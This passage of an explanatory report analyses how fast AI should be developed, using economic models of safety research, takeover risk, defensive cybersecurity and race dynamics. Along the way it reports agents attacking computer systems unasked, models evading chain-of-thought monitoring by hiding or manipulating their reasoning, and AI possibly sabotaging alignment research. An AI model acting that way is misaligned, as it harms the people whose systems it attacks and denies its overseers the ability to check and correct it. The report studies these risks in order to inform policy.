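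One recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up the technology by each date and changes as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might allow a company to serve 1 million users this year and 10 million next year if no serious harm has appeared. The regulator sets the cap for each date at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has.

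Of the rules considered, including taxes, none gives a better worst-case guarantee than a cap, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. In the worst case, the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't and goes right up to the cap, which is what the regulator would have done anyway. If the company stays below the cap even though it is more willing than society to take risks, it has found a reason for caution, and society benefits from its restraint. But a cap may not work best on average, and a regulator who understood the company well might do better with another rule.

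The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change may hold back or rush ahead to influence them. The result still holds if safety research can make a harmful technology safe over time, even when this is harder at a larger scale.

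The model includes only one company and a regulator that can enforce its limit, so it leaves out foreign rivals and secret development. It also can't determine how strict the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. Someone more worried about irreversible damage could accept their theorem and still set a much lower limit.

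These models disagree in large part because they make different assumptions about how dangerous stagnation is and how people discover that a technology is harmful.

| Model | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, first model | Each year of AI adds growth and risk, and stopping ends the danger | Stop when *v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*, after a total risk of 33% if *γ* is 1 or 4% if *γ* is 2 |
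| Jones, second model | One risk of extinction on adoption | If *γ* is 2, accept up to 4.9%, or 29% if AI also halves mortality |
| Growiec and Prettner | Explosive growth needs an AI takeover, and life is worth far more than in Jones's model | In the main case, build only if the immediate risk is below 0.28% |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Existing technology is already dangerous, and richer societies pay for safety | Faster general progress usually lowers total risk, unless policy fails badly or speed itself adds danger |
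| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time reveals harm that people can't fully undo | Delay can be best |
| Gans | Use reveals harm | Holding back use also delays the evidence |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both use and time reveal harm, and the company is keener on risk than society | Cap the speed of scaling and revise the cap as evidence arrives |

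## Estimating how much safety extra time buys

Slowing AI development gives safety researchers more time, but this makes the world safer only if their research reduces the risk. Bostrom and Binder assumed various rates at which it might do so, but nobody has measured the real rate. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate.

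The regulator promises to keep the hazard rate below a cap. It also promises that no milestone in AI development will arrive more than a year later than it would have at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. If safety research is productive, a short delay is enough to keep the hazard rate below the cap. If it is weak, staying below the cap can require years of delay, and the regulator has to break one of its promises.

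### How computing power becomes protection

In Gan's model, a developer moving at full speed gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability work and 5 percent to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. The model covers what people in the field call the takeoff, the period from an AI that can do all software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task.

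Safety research builds up knowledge, which lowers the hazard rate of every later system by the same proportion. In the main scenario, a month of research with the usual 5 percent of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Extra computing power has steeply diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, as when staff study systems already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Giving safety research all the computing power, 20 times its usual share, therefore speeds up learning by a factor of only 0.5 + 0.5 × √20, or 2.74.

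The catastrophe here is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Half of the danger is state risk and half is step risk, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff. Because the danger changes so quickly, the model uses a continuous hazard rate, which can exceed 1 a month. If the hazard over a period adds up to *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75 percent chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

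### Where the numbers come from

Most of the important inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which proposes American regulations, including four ways of slowing down. In its worked example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation that capped each company's risk might lower this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The 12-month deadline comes from the same group's estimate, as Gan reports it, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped.

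These risk figures are judgements rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain and gives its figures only as an example. It uses a cap of 1 percent risk per company per month, which it calls enormously high. By comparison, the American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Gan's cap is slightly looser than the AI Futures Project's, at 0.0492 a month for three companies together.

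The productivity of safety research is a judgement too. Gan worked backwards to find the rate at which a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If *σ* is the monthly rate of learning and *t* the length of the pause in months, the total hazard is

0.00235 × (1 − e^(−*σt*)) / *σ* + 1.386 × e^(−*σt*).

The first term is the danger while waiting, which is small because the starting system is fairly safe. The second is the danger of the later takeoff, reduced by what researchers learned. With a *σ* of 0.0861, a 12-month pause gives 0.018 + 0.493 = 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

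Other estimates of the risk are lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so they can't simply replace the 75 percent.

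### When both promises can't hold

Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final system would be 2.82 a month, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. That rate is about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times to reach the cap (2^5.8 is about 57). If all the computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months.

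The developer has 30 months, counting the 18-month takeoff and the 12 months of permitted delay. The safety research takes 17.2 months at the assumed productivity and would take about 34 months at half that. If safety research is less than 17.2 / 30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed, the developer cannot keep both promises under any policy. Even this limit is optimistic, because it assumes safety research uses all the computing power for 30 months, leaving none for building the final system.

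Gan repeats the calculation with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the limit is 0.57 every time. In these calculations, the cap shrinks in proportion to the risk, to 0.0037 a month when the full-speed risk is 10 percent. If someone believes the 10 percent figure but accepts the original cap, the final system needs only about two halvings, and research could be as little as 0.21 times as productive as assumed before both promises became impossible. A lower estimate of the danger therefore makes the promises easier to keep only if people don't also demand a stricter cap.

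### Learning first, then resuming development

One policy that can keep both promises starts with a year in which the developer does only safety research. During that year, the best system doesn't improve, customers get no services, and the developer's computing power quadruples. Capability work would have used half of the developer's computing power at the start of the year, and that amount is now an eighth of the total. The developer can therefore follow its original path exactly one year late and give the other seven eighths to safety research.

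This works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. This threshold is above 0.57 mainly because developing the final system adds step risk equal to its state risk, and removing that step risk takes one more halving. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. If research is as productive as assumed, the chance is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but all of it over the first two, because they get nothing until the takeoff ends in month 30. The five-year loss is small because services improve so quickly that most of their value comes later. If the takeoff would have lasted 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss rises to 43 percent.

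Cheaper versions give customers more of the computing power but require more productive research.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that works | Risk at assumed productivity | Services lost over five years | Over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of learning, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| A year of learning, then the usual 5 percent to safety | 1.08 | 9% (breaks the cap) | 4.7% | 51% |
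| 7.5 months of learning, then 40 percent to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

If a regulator could show that research is at least as productive as assumed, customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be valuable even if the research itself didn't change.

The policy also depends on early lessons still applying to later systems. If half the knowledge becomes useless by the end of the takeoff, research has to be 1.07 times as productive as assumed, rather than 0.69 times.

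### When delay backfires

Keeping to the cap can increase the total risk if research is unproductive. Suppose research is a quarter as productive as assumed and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent. In Gan's simulation, a developer that slows just enough to stay below the cap falls 52 months behind. The total risk rises to 95 percent because the danger, though lower in any one month, lasts for many more months.

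In the extreme case where safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability work to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the risk by about 5 points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous system. A 12-month pause at the very start still lowers the risk by almost 5 points, because the developer resumes with more computing power and gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster. The pause's benefit depends on step risk not growing when development speeds up. If it does grow, the catch-up after the pause could be harmful, which is the overhang worry.

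### A year or two, or many years

Amodei believes that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. They are partly addressing different questions, because a delay can remove most of the danger without making the remaining risk very small.

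The table uses the formula for a pause at the start to give the chance of catastrophe for pauses of different lengths. It assumes that safety research keeps its usual 5 percent share and that the risk at full speed is 75 percent.

| Length of pause | Research half as productive as assumed | As assumed | Twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 57% | 40% | 17% |
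| 2 years | 41% | 18% | 3.5% |
| 4 years | 20% | 5% | 1.4% |

In the middle column, two years remove about three quarters of the risk, as Amodei's optimism would suggest, but the remaining 18 percent is far from small. Getting down to 5 percent takes four years, which is closer to Lifland's view. Amodei also thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, but doing so in only a year or two requires either a lower starting risk or research well over twice as productive as Gan assumed.

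Amodei has commercial interests in the matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace. The claim that a manageable delay is enough suits such a company better than the claim that development must stop for many years. Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, is less encouraging. He says the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to.

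The delay Anthropic has promised is also much shorter than a year. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for capability research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this plainly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extreme capabilities, so the waits would total 84 days. Even if all capability work stopped for those 84 days, which the promise doesn't require, risk would fall only from 75 to about 67 percent under the formula.

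### Does safety research need the newest systems?

Some people favour speed because they think researchers can't make a dangerous system safe until they have something like it to study. The field's history gives this argument some support. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined" with progress in AI as a whole. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to training the early AI assistants. Another is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful intent. Advances in reasoning models made this method possible.

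But researchers' need for capable systems to study, which was a reason to build today's models, no longer clearly favours building their successors sooner. If Amodei is right that today's models, unlike those of 2023, are worth extra time to study, researchers already have plenty to work on and need more time to do it before the next models arrive.

A better argument for speed is that stronger AI could *do* the safety research. *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay on what success at AI safety would involve, predicts that adequate safeguards for AI far beyond human ability will probably exist only after a surge of AI-accelerated safety research. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a 2025 account by an outsider, attributes a similar plan to Anthropic: reach roughly human-level AI quickly, use it for alignment research, and perhaps slow down briefly once the lead over China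 is more secure. Pachocki also wants OpenAI to build an automated researcher and use it to work on alignment.

If this works, a month of research with such a system could be worth many months today. But people would have to trust its work. The AI Futures Project warns that AI systems may become able to sabotage research and to align their successors with themselves instead of with humans. A system strong enough to solve alignment may therefore also be strong enough to mislead the people checking its solution. The plan could still work, but somebody has to develop reliable checks first, and that takes time too.

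Some safety research depends less on new systems. ARC, which works on the theory of alignment, reports that its technical agenda has developed considerably over about 15 months. A new guiding principle led to concrete technical problems, and progress on those clarified the overall goal and led to further progress. This suggests researchers can advance the theory if they have time, but it doesn't show how much safer any real system would become. Pachocki thinks a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise from their training is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI.

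The results of 2026 are mixed. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of other values they had learned in training. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk report, attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities.

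OpenAI is also becoming less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki explains that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, so the reasoning is no longer free from pressure to look good. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. The advances that made this method possible are therefore now weakening it, which is some evidence for the version of Gan's model in which safety knowledge fades, and so for needing more time than the main scenario allows.

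None of this evidence shows how fast research reduces the chance of catastrophe. "Significantly better aligned" could mean one halving of the hazard or a tenth of a halving. The evidence does make it hard to defend the extreme positions that safety research can't progress without ever-faster capability work, or that a pause at any point in the past would have been equally useful. Pachocki wants both automated alignment research and slowdowns, and believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people need them to defend against other AI.

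Extra time can also be useful even if it doesn't produce better alignment methods. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes progress in making AI safe from progress in evaluating how risky it is. Gan assumes the regulator can already measure the hazard rate perfectly. Real regulators would have to spend some of the extra time learning to measure it so that they could tell whether a developer was below the cap.

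### Early or late delay

In Gan's main scenario, a month of delay helps most at the start. The research done in that month reduces all the danger still ahead, and waiting adds little danger because the first system is fairly safe. At the usual 5 percent share, the month cuts hazard by 0.0861 × 1.386 and adds about 0.002, a net reduction of 0.117. By month 16 of the 18, another month of delay does more harm than good, because the current system is already dangerous and little of the takeoff is left to make safer.

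The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view and cares most about slowing down late, because going too fast is more dangerous then and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. It objects to fixed limits on computing power for capability work partly because most of the extra time from such limits comes while AI is still relatively weak.

Gan tests two reasons for waiting. Stronger systems may make safety research three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and half of what researchers learn at the beginning may no longer apply by then. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause in which safety research gets the computing power that capability work would have used.

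| Productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both reasons apply, and even then the gain is 3 points. This is mainly because the model puts a quarter of the full-speed hazard before AI reaches the halfway point in capability. If the developer pauses there, even perfect research can't remove that quarter, which alone amounts to a 29 percent chance of catastrophe. An immediate pause leaves a total risk of 15 percent in the main scenario.

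That result would change if nearly all the hazard came at the end. If only 5 percent of it came before halfway, perfect research from then on could reduce the total risk to about 7 percent. Productivity might also more than triple, since Christiano guesses that late safety work has a tenfold or larger advantage. The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore more about how dangerous the middle of the takeoff is and how much better the research will get than about the value of time.

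A cap makes late delay riskier, because a pause can't undo a breach. In the last row of the table, it is best to wait until month 9. Under a cap of 0.15 a month, about three times the main one, a pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, research is still too unproductive for 12 months of it to protect the final systems, and after that the hazard has already passed the cap. Under the main cap, no starting date works. A regulator who saves the whole year of delay for the end therefore has to know, to within a few months, how far through the takeoff AI is.

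## Checking which capabilities arrive first and whether society can absorb them

Slowing all technologies down is one way to gain time for protection, but the order in which they arrive can matter more than their overall speed. A vaccine developed a year before somebody engineers the virus can prevent an outbreak, but if it comes a year afterwards, many people will already have died, even though biology advanced at the same average pace in both cases. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential development.

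### From nanotechnology to defensive AI

Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought people could rarely prevent a profitable technology permanently, but could influence which technologies came first. He wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons, such as tiny machines that copy themselves, to be in place before many governments could use those weapons. He also listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help with the other dangers.

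*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the same principle but includes advanced AI, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, among the technologies to delay while people invest in AI safety and biosafety. An extra year before superintelligence might reduce the total risk even if nobody could delay the other technologies, because AI is probably the largest step risk. But waiting centuries would probably be unwise, because other dangerous technologies would eventually add more risk each year than alignment research removed.

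Later proposals distinguish between uses of technology, both in AI and in other fields. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as air filtration and secure software. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), urged them to use this "defenders' window" to repair weaknesses that had built up for years.

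### When one model supplies both attack and defence

The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could hold back only the harmful technologies. In a passage quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he wrote that the parts of technology are too intertwined to suppress some of them in the long run without ending all technological progress. He said attempts to separate secret military science from open science had succeeded only briefly, for perhaps five years.

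General-purpose AI makes this objection stronger because a developer can hardly train a model's defensive skills without also training its offensive ones. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital or a criminal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the letter's signatories expected more attacks as companies kept building models that could be used for both attack and defense.

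A developer can still choose who uses a new ability first. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's broad release, it said the model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber functions at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a restriction works only until someone else offers a comparable model.

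But a temporary head start may be all that defenders need, and von Neumann's half-decade would be a long time in computing. Whether it would be enough depends on how long the repairs take. In *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure would come within two years, and that cheap technology had left organisations with longstanding weaknesses. Many of those organisations need money and engineers more than a stronger model, so governments can speed up much of the protection without speeding up AI.

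### How to compare the delays

We can judge a proposed change of pace by listing the benefits and dangers people expect, then asking whether each one needs a more capable model and what else has to happen before it affects anyone.

| Effect | Needs a more capable model? | What else it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| A drug that no existing system could design | Yes | Trials, approval and manufacture |
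| Better reading of breast scans | No, existing systems help | Trials and purchase by hospitals |
| Better hurricane forecasts | Not a more capable general model | Comparison with real storms |
| More finished software | Partly | Review, testing and customers |
| Discovery of a hidden flaw in a security system | Often | Somebody who looks for it |
| Replacement of that system | Usually not | Standards, engineers, money and new equipment |
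| Harmful action by an AI agent nobody instructed to do harm | Often | Very little once the agent is running |

Slowing frontier AI development mainly delays the effects that need a more capable model. Among those effects in this list, the dangers need few further steps once the model exists, while the drug still needs years of trials. This favours some slowing, unless the benefits are much larger than the dangers or depend on an early start.

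### What AI had delivered by late 2026

The best evidence in medicine comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

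The women entered the trial in 2021 and 2022, and researchers then had to wait to see which cancers the screening had missed. Faster AI progress would not have shortened that wait.

Newer systems do better in tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reported that the company's system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. Because the cases were simulated, the result doesn't show how many patients would recover.

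Weather forecasters adopted AI faster, partly because they can check their predictions against each storm within days. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The extra day of warning is a large benefit, but it comes from a specialised weather model. The Swedish radiologists also used a specialised system, so a limit on the most capable general models might not affect either.

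AI's effect on the whole economy is small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Output figures miss some benefits, such as better storm warnings, but would show it if AI had already transformed most people's work.

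Furman's estimate also includes a gain that does depend on the pace of AI progress. Companies build data centres because they expect rapid progress, so a slowdown that discouraged construction would reduce output at once, even if existing AI remained just as useful.

In programming, AI can increase the amount of coding more than the amount of software released. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But MIT Sloan (September 2026), in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reported that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise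 to match. With a 180 percent increase in coding activity, each release involved more than twice as much of it as before (2.8 / 1.3 = 2.15).

### Does a slower frontier lose much while adoption lags?

When people have barely absorbed today's models, slower progress at the frontier loses very little if new systems have to wait in a queue. Suppose a hospital group can introduce two AI systems a year and ten are already waiting. The group can't introduce a system invented in year 2 until year 5, so patients lose nothing if its developer finishes it in year 3 instead.

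When a benefit follows its invention by a fixed time, a year's delay at the frontier delays the benefit by a full year, however long that fixed time is. If trials and approval take seven years, for example, a drug designed in 2030 reaches patients in 2037, and one designed in 2031 reaches them in 2038. Any deaths the drug would have prevented in that extra year still occur.

Programming looks more like the queue, because the number of people who can review and release software seems to limit what reaches customers. Drug development is closer to the fixed delay, though a shortage of trial patients or laboratory staff could create a queue there too. Better models might shorten the programming queue, for instance if their code needed less checking. Hong found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, which suggests that unreliability is one of the limits on adoption.

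The claim is therefore strongest for ordinary office and software work over the next few years and weakest for cures that only a future AI system could find. The prospect of such cures is much of the argument for faster progress.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

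Two days earlier, the NCSC had confirmed that a discovery reported through US classified channels was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The agency saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

The replacement already existed, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released three standards for post-quantum cryptography in August 2024, as NIST's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* records. These methods use different mathematics from the methods with the new weaknesses. The protective technology therefore came first by more than two years, although cryptographers had designed it for a different danger, future quantum computers.

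Post-quantum cryptography takes much longer to install than to invent. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) reports that getting from a standard to full use has historically taken 10 to 20 years, because companies have to build the algorithms into products that other organisations then buy and install. At that rate, the switch would finish between 2034 and 2044.

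Worry about quantum computers had already shortened this timetable. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a June 2026 executive order moved the main US federal deadline from 2035 to the end of 2030 for the methods that set up secret keys and the end of 2031 for digital signatures. After the AI discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive networks to accelerate immediately. Eight large technology companies backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The NCSC kept its date of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but said it was not optional.

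*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a security executive who expected critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff to have the most difficulty switching quickly. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warnings that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Switching later can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied. If an organisation uses the old encryption in 2030 for a message that must stay secret for ten years, that encryption has to hold until 2040.

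If every AI milestone had come two years sooner, the announcement would have come in December 2024, only four months after the new standards. Human cryptographers and officials produced those standards and would probably not have finished much earlier, and few organisations would have begun to switch. A two-year delay in AI would have moved the announcement to December 2028, when far more of the switch would have been complete. The NCSC says post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

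The case for speed is that someone hostile might have found the weaknesses first and kept quiet. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution in publishing discoveries but argues that slowing discovery itself would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

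Matthew Green, another cryptographer, said in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old methods and could test the new ones first (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had just described an example, in which a model helped researchers greatly weaken a proposed signature scheme that no production system was using.

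The same ability can also weaken the replacement. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that on November 30 Anthropic published separate research that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards, but posed no practical risk. Organisations therefore need systems that let them change the algorithm again without rebuilding everything.

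We can weigh these arguments by comparing the date when organisations finish replacing a weak method to the date when attackers learn to break it. Suppose that without a warning, organisations would finish in 2031 and attackers would succeed in 2030, leaving one year of exposure. If a warning brings the replacement forward by two years and the attack by one, both happen in 2029 and there is no exposure. If the warning instead helps attackers succeed in 2027, the exposure grows to two years. Leaving the attack methods out of the warning makes the better outcome more likely.

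Unlike an early warning, faster AI progress lets everyone with a strong model find weaknesses sooner, while purchasing and installation speed up much less. The December case is therefore good evidence for using existing models to search for weaknesses early and telling defenders first, but weak evidence for building stronger models sooner, unless hostile groups would get them just as soon anyway.

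### Jobs, power and the time people need to adjust

Koh and Sanguanmoo say that slower scaling gives people time to develop protections, including laws and economic policies as well as vaccines and safety research. The pace can matter for employment even if the same number of jobs eventually disappear. Suppose AI removes a fifth of the jobs in an occupation with 100,000 workers, of whom 5 percent retire or leave each year. If this takes five years, employers can cut the jobs without dismissing anyone and still hire a few newcomers. If it takes two, 90,250 workers remain for 80,000 jobs, so about 10,000 people lose their jobs and no newcomers are hired.

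Slow adoption protects some workers for now. The programming studies suggest people are still needed to turn extra code into finished products. But unused capability can build up in the meantime, much like an overhang of chips. If a later model could also review the code, employers might make several years' worth of changes at once. However, faster growth would give governments more money to compensate people who lose their jobs, if they could collect and distribute it in time.

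Political institutions have fixed timetables too. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years. METR's time horizons grow about a hundredfold in that time at their recent rate, or about elevenfold at the older rate. Slower progress gives voters and courts more chances to respond before a company or government gains an ability that others can't check, though they may not use them.

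The cryptographic discoveries gave a small number of people that kind of advantage. Two companies knew about weaknesses in systems that the public relies on, and they consulted one government about what to disclose and when. Britain learned of the discovery through classified channels, and its cyber agency referred questions about the discoverers' identity to the NSA. Secrecy was reasonable because publishing the methods could have helped attackers. But restrictions that give defenders a head start also leave decisions about dangerous abilities to the few organisations that have them. The faster such abilities arrive, the more of these decisions those organisations will make before outsiders can review them.

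## Allowing for rivals and for slowdowns that fail

No single company or government may be able to bring about the pace that is best for the world. If the United States holds back a dangerous system for two years and China builds it after one, the world gains only one year, and China decides how carefully to proceed. For this reason, many people who accept that AI is dangerous oppose slowing down.

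### The premises of the race argument

The race argument assumes that whoever first builds sufficiently powerful AI gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, that a rival would build it less carefully or use it worse, and that slowing down gives up the lead.

Mateusz, who studied the argument at the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that any country can soon gain a decisive advantage, which Bostrom's 2014 book defines as one large enough for complete world domination. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to achieve its aims, and China is much closer to an equal. Advocates of racing reply that self-improving AI systems could open a far wider gap, but nobody knows how soon such improvement would come or how far it would go. If it doesn't produce a decisive advantage, the race could end in a standoff like the nuclear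 one, with more dangerous weapons on both sides. Believing in a decisive advantage is also dangerous, because a government that expects its rival to gain one has a reason to attack first.

Despite these doubts, a lead still has some value, because a country can reasonably fear a rival with somewhat better cyberweapons. But the less a lead is worth, the less risk to everybody's lives it justifies.

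On the second premise, Grace questions how much it matters who wins. If a rival built safe superintelligence, it might use it about as well as we would. The usual answer is that a foolish winner could permanently impose whatever values it holds at the time. Grace built a simple model in which a developer's best choice is to put everything into safety even though its rival puts everything into speed.

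In that model, an AI built without any safety work has a 14 percent chance of turning out badly. The developer would always make good use of a safe AI, but the rival would waste one 5 percent of the time. A developer that works only on safety always loses the race, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival. If both sides race, the chance of the best outcome is 86 percent whoever wins. If the developer works on safety instead, the rival's AI has roughly an even chance of being safe, and the chance of the best outcome is about ½ × 95 + ½ × 86, or 90.5 percent. Racing would be the better of these two choices only if the rival had more than a 14 percent chance of wasting a safe AI.

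### Races that aren't worth winning

Grace also compares three games in which two players decide whether to build something. Each player has 10 units of wealth, and building costs 1. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In what Grace calls a suicide race, both players lose everything if anyone builds. In the third game, these two outcomes are equally likely. The table shows one player's gain or loss.

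| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | Even chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Building is always the better choice in the arms race and always the worse one in the suicide race, where even the player who finishes first would have done better not to build. With an even chance of disaster, each player does best by doing whatever the rival does, so both can safely hold back as long as each expects the other to.

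If *p* is the chance of disaster, building alone gives 9 − 20*p*. If the rival builds, building too gives −1 − 10*p*, compared with −10 for holding back. Whatever the rival does, a player should therefore build if *p* is below 45 percent and hold back if it is above 90 percent. Between those values, the player should do what the rival does.

The payoffs are made up, as Grace says. If extinction were worse relative to the gains from winning, the 45 percent threshold would be lower. The 90 percent threshold would stay the same, because in this game a second builder doesn't add to the danger. The example still shows that having a rival isn't enough to justify racing. It also shows why beliefs about the danger matter. A government that puts the danger at 10 percent will build regardless, and a rival that puts it at 60 percent will then build too. Evidence that convinced the first government the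 danger was much higher could keep both from building, even without a treaty.

### How competition erodes safety

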